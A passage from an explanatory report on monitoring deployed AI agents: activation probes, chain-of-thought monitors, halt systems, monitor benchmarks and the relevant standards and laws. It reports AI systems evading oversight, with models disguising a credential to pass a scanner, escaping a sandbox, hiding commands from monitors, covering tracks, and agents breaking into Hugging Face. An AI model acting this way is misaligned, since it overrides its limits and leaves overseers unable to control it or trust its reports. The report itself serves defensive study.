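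On four models with up to 30 billion parameters, this approach performed about as well as computing every term, and on average it needed little more computation than an ordinary probe. Oldfield and colleagues average the activations over the whole prompt before applying the probe, so their method may have the same trouble with long prompts.

### Detecting cyber misuse in agents

A coding agent may work for hours, and harmless and harmful steps can alternate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues built for this setting at the AI company Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, so each token's score can reflect what the user asked much earlier.

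The probe's training data consisted of trajectories, the full records of agents' tasks. A language model divided each trajectory into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled most chunks harmful or harmless. Training on these labels teaches the probe to flag a harmful request but not the refusal that follows. When Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with one label per trajectory, those probes were slightly better at recognising harmful trajectories but much worse at finding the harmful part.

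They tested the probe at two thresholds, chosen to flag at most 1% or 5% of a separate set of harmless trajectories.

| Result | 1% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmful trajectories caught | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Harmless test trajectories flagged | 0.98% | 5.44% |
| Harmless coding sessions with real users flagged | 0.09% | 0.56% |

At the 5% threshold, a general-purpose language model, Kimi K3, caught only 72.7% of the harmful chunks. The comparison favours the probe because the same process labelled both the probe's training data and the test data. On a separate set of single requests about cyberattacks, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare.

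The probe also flagged most attacks that had already succeeded against Reflection AI's own model. Without the probe, 8.27% of the recorded attempts had succeeded. Counting only the successes that the probe had not flagged by the end of the reply lowers that figure to 0.56%. But the attempts covered 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of them. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how well the probe would withstand someone trying to avoid it.

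### Running probes on live servers

The mix of requests in a server's batch changes with every token, so software for a live probe has to work out at each step which activations belong to which request. Khatri's Undercurrent does this for vLLM, a popular serving system. An operator chooses which layers and tokens to examine, and whether each probe can stop the reply or only observe.

When a probe falls behind the model it monitors, the operator can either lose data or slow the model down. Khatri tested this with a probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. With data loss allowed, the model ran at nearly full speed, but the probe missed about half of the activations. When the software had to keep every activation, the model ran at less than half its normal speed.

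When a probe triggers a stop in vLLM, the server finishes the current step before ending the request, so at least one more token may appear. If the server waits for a slow probe, every customer in the batch waits too.

Khatri measured the overhead with GPT-2, a very small model, on a laptop without a GPU. Eight probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7%. A GPU produces tokens much faster, so the same probes would take up a larger share of the time. Khatri has not yet published figures for a GPU.

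Alfano and colleagues tested a probe on a large model running on modern GPUs, holding back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four GPUs, the server produced 4.8% fewer tokens, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth GPU just for the probe reduced the loss in output to 0.6%, but the operator then has to pay for 25% more GPUs.

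An operator may want to run many probes, each for a different behaviour, and to know why one raised an alarm. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) describes probes that people can read. A separate network converts the activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as a prize offer or a personal greeting. Each probe is a short logical rule over these features, such as "flag if feature A or feature B appears, but not feature C". A vLLM server running 1,000 of these probes kept 97–98% of its normal speed.

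The probes used an average of 3.8 features each and were right 80.49% of the time on 24 tasks, such as recognising spam. The best conventional probes reached 83.84%. Spanioli and David took these tasks from existing benchmarks, so they have not shown that the probes can detect unsafe behaviour in live traffic. The speed test also included some artificial probes and measured only how fast they ran.

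The email assistant's company can run a text classifier on its own machines, because it has both the emails and the replies. It could also train a probe, since the model's weights are public, but the hosting firm would have to agree to run it, because the activations from live exchanges exist only on the firm's servers. Khatri warns that a probe may become less accurate when the model or the prompt template changes, so the probe may stop working if the firm swaps the model.

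### Why most alarms can be false

As in the first section's example, most of an accurate monitor's alarms can be false when harmful exchanges are rare. The problem remains even at a very low flag rate. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and flags 500 exchanges in total, which is the same 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic reported. Then

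9 / 500 = 1.8%

of the flags are correct. The other 491 interrupt people who have done nothing wrong, even though the monitor catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,000 harmless ones.

For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only nine of the 999,990 harmless exchanges, or about one in 111,000. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful instead of ten, the original monitor would catch 900 of them, and about 65% of its flags would be correct. The flag rate in the Anthropic paper cannot be used to calculate how many flags were correct, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained.

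A GateWatch probe with 80% accuracy would be unusable as the only check on such traffic. If it wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless exchanges, that would be about 200,000 of the million. It might still be useful as the first stage of a cascade, though it would save much less compute than Anthropic's probe if it escalated 20% of traffic.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate for each check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

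1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

With 20 checks, it is 64%. A false-alarm rate that seems acceptable for a single chat message can therefore make an agent unusable.

A high AUC, meaning that harmful cases usually score higher than harmless ones, does not guarantee a useful alarm. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool result. The probe had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. These figures are rough, because the 38 positive cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set before the test.

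Choosing a threshold also takes more data than many evaluations contain. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, an operator needs scores from at least 59 independent harmless cases, with the threshold set at the highest score. A limit of 0.05% requires about 6,000 cases. The email assistant receives that many messages in a day, but replies in the same thread resemble one another and do not count as independent cases.

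## Reviewing what agents do and acting on alerts

A monitor that scores one exchange at a time can miss harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose the email assistant looks up a confidential contract, copies its prices into the notes of a calendar entry and, an hour later, invites a supplier to that meeting. Searching, taking notes and sending invitations are all part of its job, but together they give the supplier the prices. A monitor has to read the agent's whole trajectory to catch this.

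### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable outcome

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two cases of this problem from limited internal use of an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods. In one, the model was supposed to solve a problem but found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential, stating both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

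OpenAI concluded that each step a model takes can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Controls that allow, block or ask about single actions don't address this, and a model that works for days has time to learn what they miss.

The other case shows why timing matters. The model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It had been told to post results only to the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to keep it off the outside network) and then publishing its method. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already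 seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue.

### What a log has to contain

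Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a trajectory as an ordered series of messages, each with a sender, recipient and content. Reviewers can follow a conversation from these messages, but they often need more to reconstruct a task. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report several cases in which the important evidence was outside the messages. The table includes these and other cases at OpenAI.

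| What to log | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|
| Every message, with its time, sender and recipient | An instruction from a user and the same instruction in a tool result call for different responses |
| The chain of thought, where the model provides one | The long-running model's reasoning stated that it was avoiding a scanner |
| Tool calls with their full inputs and results | Models uploaded data to public file-hosting services without asking the user |
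| Blocked attempts and requests for approval | A block followed by a disguised second attempt reveals more than either step alone |
| Summaries the agent writes for its own later use | An unreleased model put instructions to ignore developer messages into 27 such summaries |
| Other agents and sessions that the agent starts | Coding agents called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions |
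| Reads and writes in shared storage | Agents in separate training runs used an internal software repository as a message board |
| The version of each component, and the monitor's scores | Reviewers have to know which system acted, and whether the monitor reacted |

The company's own software carries out the email assistant's tool calls, so the company can log most of this itself. But it needs the hosting firm to return the chain of thought, and it can take the component versions from the manifest. The assistant must not be able to edit the log. In one case Fried and Sabin describe, models left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating.

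### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a second language model that reads an agent's reasoning along with its actions. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out and can help reviewers tell a mistake from a deliberate attempt to avoid a restriction.

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor of this kind for the coding agents that its staff use. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, and it received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chain of thought. The system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It reviewed actions only after agents had taken them, although SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version could eventually check them beforehand.

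Over five months the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the top level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. If the total was 20 million, moderate alerts came from about one trajectory in 20,000. The unmonitored 0.1% could have been 20,000 trajectories, far more than the number of alerts. OpenAI said that most of this traffic came from custom or local set-ups, which may not resemble the monitored traffic.

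The monitor found agents encoding commands to hide them from monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. It found no sabotage and no deliberate underperformance on tests. After an automated script asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began replying with text designed to hijack whoever was asking. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while some readers thought the agent was trying to end the exchange. Both had the same transcript, so even a complete log may not show why an agent did something.

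OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees raised independently, along with others they had missed. One reader objected that this is an easy standard to meet, because an attack designed to avoid detection might escape both the employees and the monitor. An OpenAI researcher replied that current models seem unable to control what they write in their chain of thought, so a monitor should catch them planning such an attack. The researcher added that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion was now a high priority.

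That reply depends on the reasoning staying honest, and training can undermine this. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals bad behaviour, the model may learn to leave out the evidence while behaving just as badly. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats how to monitor models without rewarding this concealment as a separate problem.

### Whether a model would report its own kind

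Another reader objected that companies monitor AI systems because they do not fully trust them, yet OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor agents built on the same technology. If those models began to scheme, the monitor might deliberately not report them.

The OpenAI researcher agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to measure collusion, but thought the most powerful models were still the best monitors on balance. Several monitors, including older models, check every trajectory, so one unreliable monitor would not be enough for a problem to go unnoticed. Most of the misbehaviour seen so far came from an excessive drive to complete the task, or appear to complete it, rather than from any longer-term goal.

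The last point is the strongest part of the reply, because a monitor has no obvious reason to protect an agent that cuts corners on its own task. But that point describes only the models of early 2026. Using older models as monitors helps only if they don't have the newer model's faults, and models from one company often share much of their training.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards to measure the full extent of their abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, although nobody had told them to target it.

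The evaluations were supposed to keep the agents apart. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that agents had left each other notes for months without employees knowing. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that keeping track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

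METR had partly foreseen the risk. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study, published that spring, of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

The March figures did not cover all of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) explains that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the training of the most advanced models, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company could therefore monitor 99.9% of its coding traffic and still miss a message board used by agents outside that traffic.

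### OpenAI's alert and halt rules

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and introduced monitoring in stages.

1. Probes examine the model's activations at every token and escalate anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators, which use progressively more computation, examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
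3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under the last rule, the teams need proof to let the agent continue but not to pause it. But if each step takes the full 30 minutes, an agent can keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is about how long the long-running model took to find a way out of its sandbox.

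OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses computation equal to roughly 20% of the inference computation it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. The company required it for all training and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its model lines. After concluding on August 7 that Astra, a more capable line, might pose a critical cybersecurity risk, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

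On September 20, soon after the new monitoring was in place, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Monitors detected it, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

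In November OpenAI announced a central halt system for its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works. Each research job has an identifier, and a monitor or a member of staff can mark the job as stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the inference software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten this delay.

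If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. By November the system covered all research on OpenAI's most advanced models. OpenAI's public services run on separate infrastructure with their own emergency procedures.

The 35-second limit starts when the instruction arrives, so it doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI has shortened that stage for one kind of incident by automatically pausing the work and alerting security staff if a research model reaches the internet. Stopping the model's output prevents further decisions, but it can't recall a file that the agent has already published.

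### How early an alarm should come

Most tests of monitors measure only whether they flag a harmful trajectory. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also measures when monitors flag it. Its about 6,200 simulated trajectories cover prompt injections in tool results and decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless.

The benchmark gives each harmful trajectory a harm window,

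W = [E, O],

where E is the message in which the agent first commits to anything harmful and O is the one in which it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects passwords from the replies and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

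Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four of them, all using the open-weight model Gemma 4. The figures are the percentages of harmful trajectories each monitor caught while wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless ones.

| What the monitor does | Decomposition, flagged | Decomposition, flagged in the window | Injection, flagged | Injection, flagged in the window |
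|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78.4 | 33.4 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
| Reads everything so far and judges the overall intent of the tasks | 95.6 | 16.6 | No usable setting | No usable setting |
| Reads everything so far and judges the agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Picks out passages from everything so far, then scores them | 93.2 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 90.0 |

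The second monitor failed on injections because it reacted to malicious text regardless of what the agent did with it. The harmless trajectories in that test contain the same injected instructions, but the agent refuses them. Even at its best setting, the monitor flagged 63% of these harmless trajectories. Judging the agent's action instead solved the problem with almost no loss in performance on decomposition attacks. This matters for the email assistant because it will receive many malicious emails that it correctly ignores.

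Nearly all the badly timed flags on decomposition attacks came too early. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures, but an operator might not. Early flags often fell on preparatory steps, and in a sample of 21, only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. When the researchers also accepted flags up to four messages before the window, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points, so the low figures in the table partly reflect a strict definition of good timing.

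Refusals were a more serious problem. The researchers created versions of the harmful trajectories in which the agent refused just when it would otherwise have committed to the harm. Most of the models they tried as monitors to judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions, well above the 10% allowance.

The results are probably optimistic for other reasons. One Gemma model completed all the trajectories and simulated the agents' tools. Language models also decided where the windows for decomposition attacks begin, and in a check of 40 trajectories, two models chose exactly the same starting message only 67.5% of the time. The researchers picked the best alarm threshold using the test data. With thresholds fixed beforehand, Gemma's share of well-timed flags on decomposition attacks fell by about 12 points on average. None of the main results involve an attacker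 trying to avoid the monitor.

### Outside doubts about monitoring at AI companies

High scores on recorded trajectories do not show that a company monitors its own agents well. Anthropic assessed its own risks in an August 2026 report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the report, says it considers three kinds of catastrophic risk, including misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and that Anthropic had raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low".

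METR examined this judgement in October 2026 in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

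The public version also discloses some warning signs, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They include a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and training that exposed the chain of thought to grading pressure. Such pressure could encourage a model to conceal its reasoning.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This weakens the reply OpenAI's researcher gave in March, which assumed that models could not control what they wrote in their reasoning.

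### From an alert to a restart

Suppose a monitor reports that the email assistant has sent a confidential thread to an unfamiliar address. The company's response has five stages.

1. **Triage.** A reviewer checks whether the alert is real, how serious it is and who needs to act. For an agent that can still send email, the company can follow OpenAI's rule and pause it unless someone quickly shows that the alert is false.
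2. **Stop.** The company disables the assistant's sending tool or halts the assistant altogether. It can do either without the hosting firm, because its own software carries out the tool calls. It should also cancel any messages waiting to go out, and stop any other agents that the assistant has started.
3. **Preserve records.** Before anyone fixes anything, the company copies the log, the current manifest, the retrieved documents and the state of the mailbox. A hurried software update could destroy the evidence.
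4. **Find the cause.** The company compares the current hashes with the manifest and asks the hosting firm for a fresh attestation report, in case the system has changed. It then searches what the assistant read for injected instructions. If it finds neither, the model itself may have misbehaved on a legitimate request.
5. **Reassess before restarting.** The company turns the incident into a new test and checks that the repaired system passes it. If the repair changes the prompt, the tools or the model, the company also has to approve a new manifest.

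OpenAI did much the same with its long-running model. It wrote new evaluations based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new monitor. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

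The replay test offers only limited reassurance, partly because OpenAI gave no counts. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. A replay may also fail to reproduce the original behaviour, because models' outputs vary and OpenAI could not recreate every environment perfectly. Better records of the environments would make them easier to recreate accurately.

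Investigators may need to look beyond the model to find the cause of an incident. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company's incidents resulted both from inadequate security controls and from capabilities that had grown faster than expected. Many security experts think basic controls would have prevented several of the incidents.

For its own training runs, OpenAI now wants to do more than fix problems successfully. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write a safety case before they continue any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this standard as a long-term aim because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

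OpenAI also sorts incidents for publication, separately from any legal duty to report them. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

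### The privacy cost of logs

The log needed for an investigation also duplicates much of the company's correspondence. It contains customers' emails, employees' requests and the model's reasoning about both, and most of the customers will not know it exists. Someone who stole the log could read much of this correspondence without breaking into the mailbox.

Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users and treat false alarms as an ethical problem as well as a practical one. A false alarm can lead a stranger to read a private exchange in which nothing went wrong. The number of people affected depends heavily on the monitor. If each of the email assistant's 10,000 daily emails started a separate task, reviewers would open about 1,000 innocent threads a day at the benchmark's 10% false-alarm rate. At one alert in 20,000, the rough upper estimate for OpenAI's coding agents,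 they would open about one every two days.

Deleting logs sooner reduces the harm from a leak but can erase the record of how a slow incident began. OpenAI's agents exchanged notes for months before the break-in, so a company that kept logs for only 30 days would have lost most of the record of those exchanges. Restricting who can read the logs instead avoids this loss, but the company still has to protect everything it keeps.

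Storing only a monitor's scores would expose much less. But if the assistant sent a thread to the wrong person, the company could see from a score that something had looked suspicious without knowing which customer to warn.

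## Judging whether the controls are adequate

An auditor, buyer or regulator may have to decide whether the email assistant's controls are good enough without having built any of them. Auditors normally compare a system with a published standard, but no finished standard covers all three controls. They have to work from drafts, general security guidance and laws, some not yet in force. These documents cover monitoring in the most detail, with some provisions for limiting untrusted input and almost none for checking which model is running.

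### NIST's review of monitoring

The main US government document on monitoring is NIST AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues published in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from across the industry. They derived six categories of monitoring from the workshops and a review of 87 papers. The last column of the table applies these categories to the email assistant.

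| Category | Question | Possible check on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Rerun the approval tests every month |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Track delays and outages at the hosting firm |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent, and is its output good? | Count how often employees rewrite its drafts |
| Security | Can the system resist attacks and misuse? | Look for injected instructions in incoming email |
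| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Check how long the company keeps customers' emails |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Check whether some groups of customers get worse replies |

Organisations often cannot see which model or data another firm's product uses. This is the closest finding to do with checking a model's identity, which has no category of its own.

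Workshop participants repeatedly said that they had no trusted standards to follow. One described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, or what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly. They wanted agreed performance baselines and thresholds for triggering a review. Without these, a supplier can truthfully tell a buyer that it monitors its system, even if it does so badly. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance fails so often.

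A single standard would be hard to write because a good measure for one product may be useless for another. A high rate of rewritten drafts could indicate a problem with an email assistant, but that measure doesn't apply to a system that predicts machine failures.

NIST AI 800-4 records opinions and sets no requirements, so a supplier cannot comply with it. Rao and colleagues stopped collecting papers in June 2025, before researchers published most of the monitors described in the previous two sections. Better methods now exist, but auditors still have no official pass mark for them.

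### NIST's unfinished control overlays

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST has been developing a series of overlays for AI since 2025, originally under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS).

On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of September 29 had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The earlier documents keep their old titles, so a buyer may see both names for the same project. The table shows each document's status on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, after that update.

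| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Concept paper for the series | Issued for comment in August 2025 |
| Overview and methodology | Outline for discussion, January 2026 |
| Overlay for predictive AI | Outline for discussion with sample controls, January 2026 |
| Overlay for generative AI | No draft listed |
| Overlay for AI developers | No draft listed |
| Overlay for AI agents | No draft listed |

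The project is behind schedule. NIST aimed to issue its first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST (2026) promised drafts of the first two volumes by that fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. It intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST released a preliminary draft of a related document, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), in December 2025.

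The email assistant would need the overlays for generative AI and agents. The outline for predictive AI covers systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants, but it gives some idea of what NIST may ask for later. It proposes controls on the origin and integrity of components, restrictions on input sources, event logging and continuous monitoring, but lists most of these by name only.

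Only a few of the controls are explained. One is to include machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model configuration in the organisation's recorded baseline, which resembles the email assistant's manifest. Another is to check incoming data for commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That check may work for sensor readings, but an auditor should not rely on it for the email assistant, given David C's objection to the SQL comparison.

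NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they find relevant. As of December 2026, it has not finished any of the COSIS overlays, so a buyer should ask any supplier that claims to comply with COSIS which document it means.

### Specific controls from RAND

The US research organisation RAND offers more specific guidance. Its *Baseline Security Controls* and the companion *Securing the AI Lifecycle* list numbered controls for each phase of a system's life. The operate phase begins when people start using the system. Controls marked II are for a company's internal operations, and those marked IE are for products that reach outsiders. The email assistant needs both, because employees use it and customers receive its messages.

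| Control | What RAND asks for in the operate phase | What those lists leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Document and review every change to training data, model code and configuration (IE.MLCM-1) | Any check of which model a hosting firm is running |
| Input isolation | Validate inputs strictly (IE.IV-1); give each application its own access token and the fewest privileges it needs (IE.ACA-2); restrict the model's access to internal services (II.NSS-2) | Any separation between the part that reads untrusted text and the part that chooses actions |
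| Monitoring | Monitor and audit interactions regularly (II.SML-1); respond to misuse (IE.IRSO-2); give people a way to report harmful outputs (IE.IRSO-1) | Any minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate |

RAND presents input validation as a defence against prompt injection. Validation works well for a date field, because the software can reject anything that is not a date. An email can legitimately contain almost any sentence, so validation can block a dangerous attachment but cannot reliably detect an injected instruction. The restrictions on privileges and internal services are more useful here because they limit the damage after an injection succeeds.

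RAND also recommends confidential computing, which encrypts data during use on protected hardware of the kind described earlier. RAND does not mention using this hardware to identify the model. A buyer whose supplier already has such hardware can also ask for attestation reports.

### Legal duties and their dates

The EU AI Act's main duties cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". High-risk systems are those used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as safety components in regulated products. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of these models can meet their duties.

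California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties in the table apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | High-risk systems, EU | Models with systemic risk, EU | Frontier developers, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system must record events automatically; providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | No duty to log each exchange | No duty to log each exchange |
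| Cybersecurity | The system must resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance | Developers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights |
| Monitoring after release | Providers must collect and analyse performance data under a written plan; deployers must monitor the system in use | Developers must keep assessing and reducing systemic risks | Developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents |
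| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days, and within 10 for a death or 2 for the most widespread harm | Without undue delay; the code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Start date | December 2, 2027 for listed uses; August 2, 2028 for regulated products | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later | January 1, 2026 |

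The duties in the first column were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not postpone the chapter containing the Act's articles on monitoring plans and incident reports. But those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems take effect at the same time as the postponed duties, so the articles probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

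In the second column, developers who released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Standards for high-risk systems are mostly missing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Following an official standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance, which the code of practice cannot. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

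These laws would probably impose few of the duties in the table on the email assistant's company. Drafting replies to customers is not a listed high-risk use, although ranking job applicants is. The rules for the most capable models apply to the developer, and neither the company nor a firm that only hosts the model normally counts as one. The size of the possible harm also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets both the European code and SB 53, counts a risk as systemic if, for example, one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A confidential thread sent to the wrong customer is far below that level. Data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force, would apply to the leak instead.

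SB 53 directly covers one failure of monitoring. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the developer can only report deception it notices, and the law sets no standard for how well its monitors must work. OpenAI's framework describes how staff find, investigate and report incidents. That description gives no detection rates, so an auditor can use it to confirm that a procedure exists but not that it works.

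None of these laws requires a hosting firm to prove to a customer which model answered a request. For high-risk systems, however, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the 2026 amendments allow fines for failing to do so. A provider could ask for attestation under such an agreement, although the article does not name a method.

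### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Rao and colleagues found no agreement on which changes should trigger a new evaluation, how often to repeat evaluations or when to stop. They list this among the field's open questions.

NIST's draft outline proposes scanning a system for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. It also warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, so a company cannot judge the effect of a change by the size of the edit. Anthropic, for example, found that adding one line to a system prompt made its coding assistant worse.

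RAND asks companies to review every change and to carry out regular security assessments after deployment. Regular assessments matter because attackers can learn new methods even if no hash in the manifest changes.

When a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification", the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which is the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

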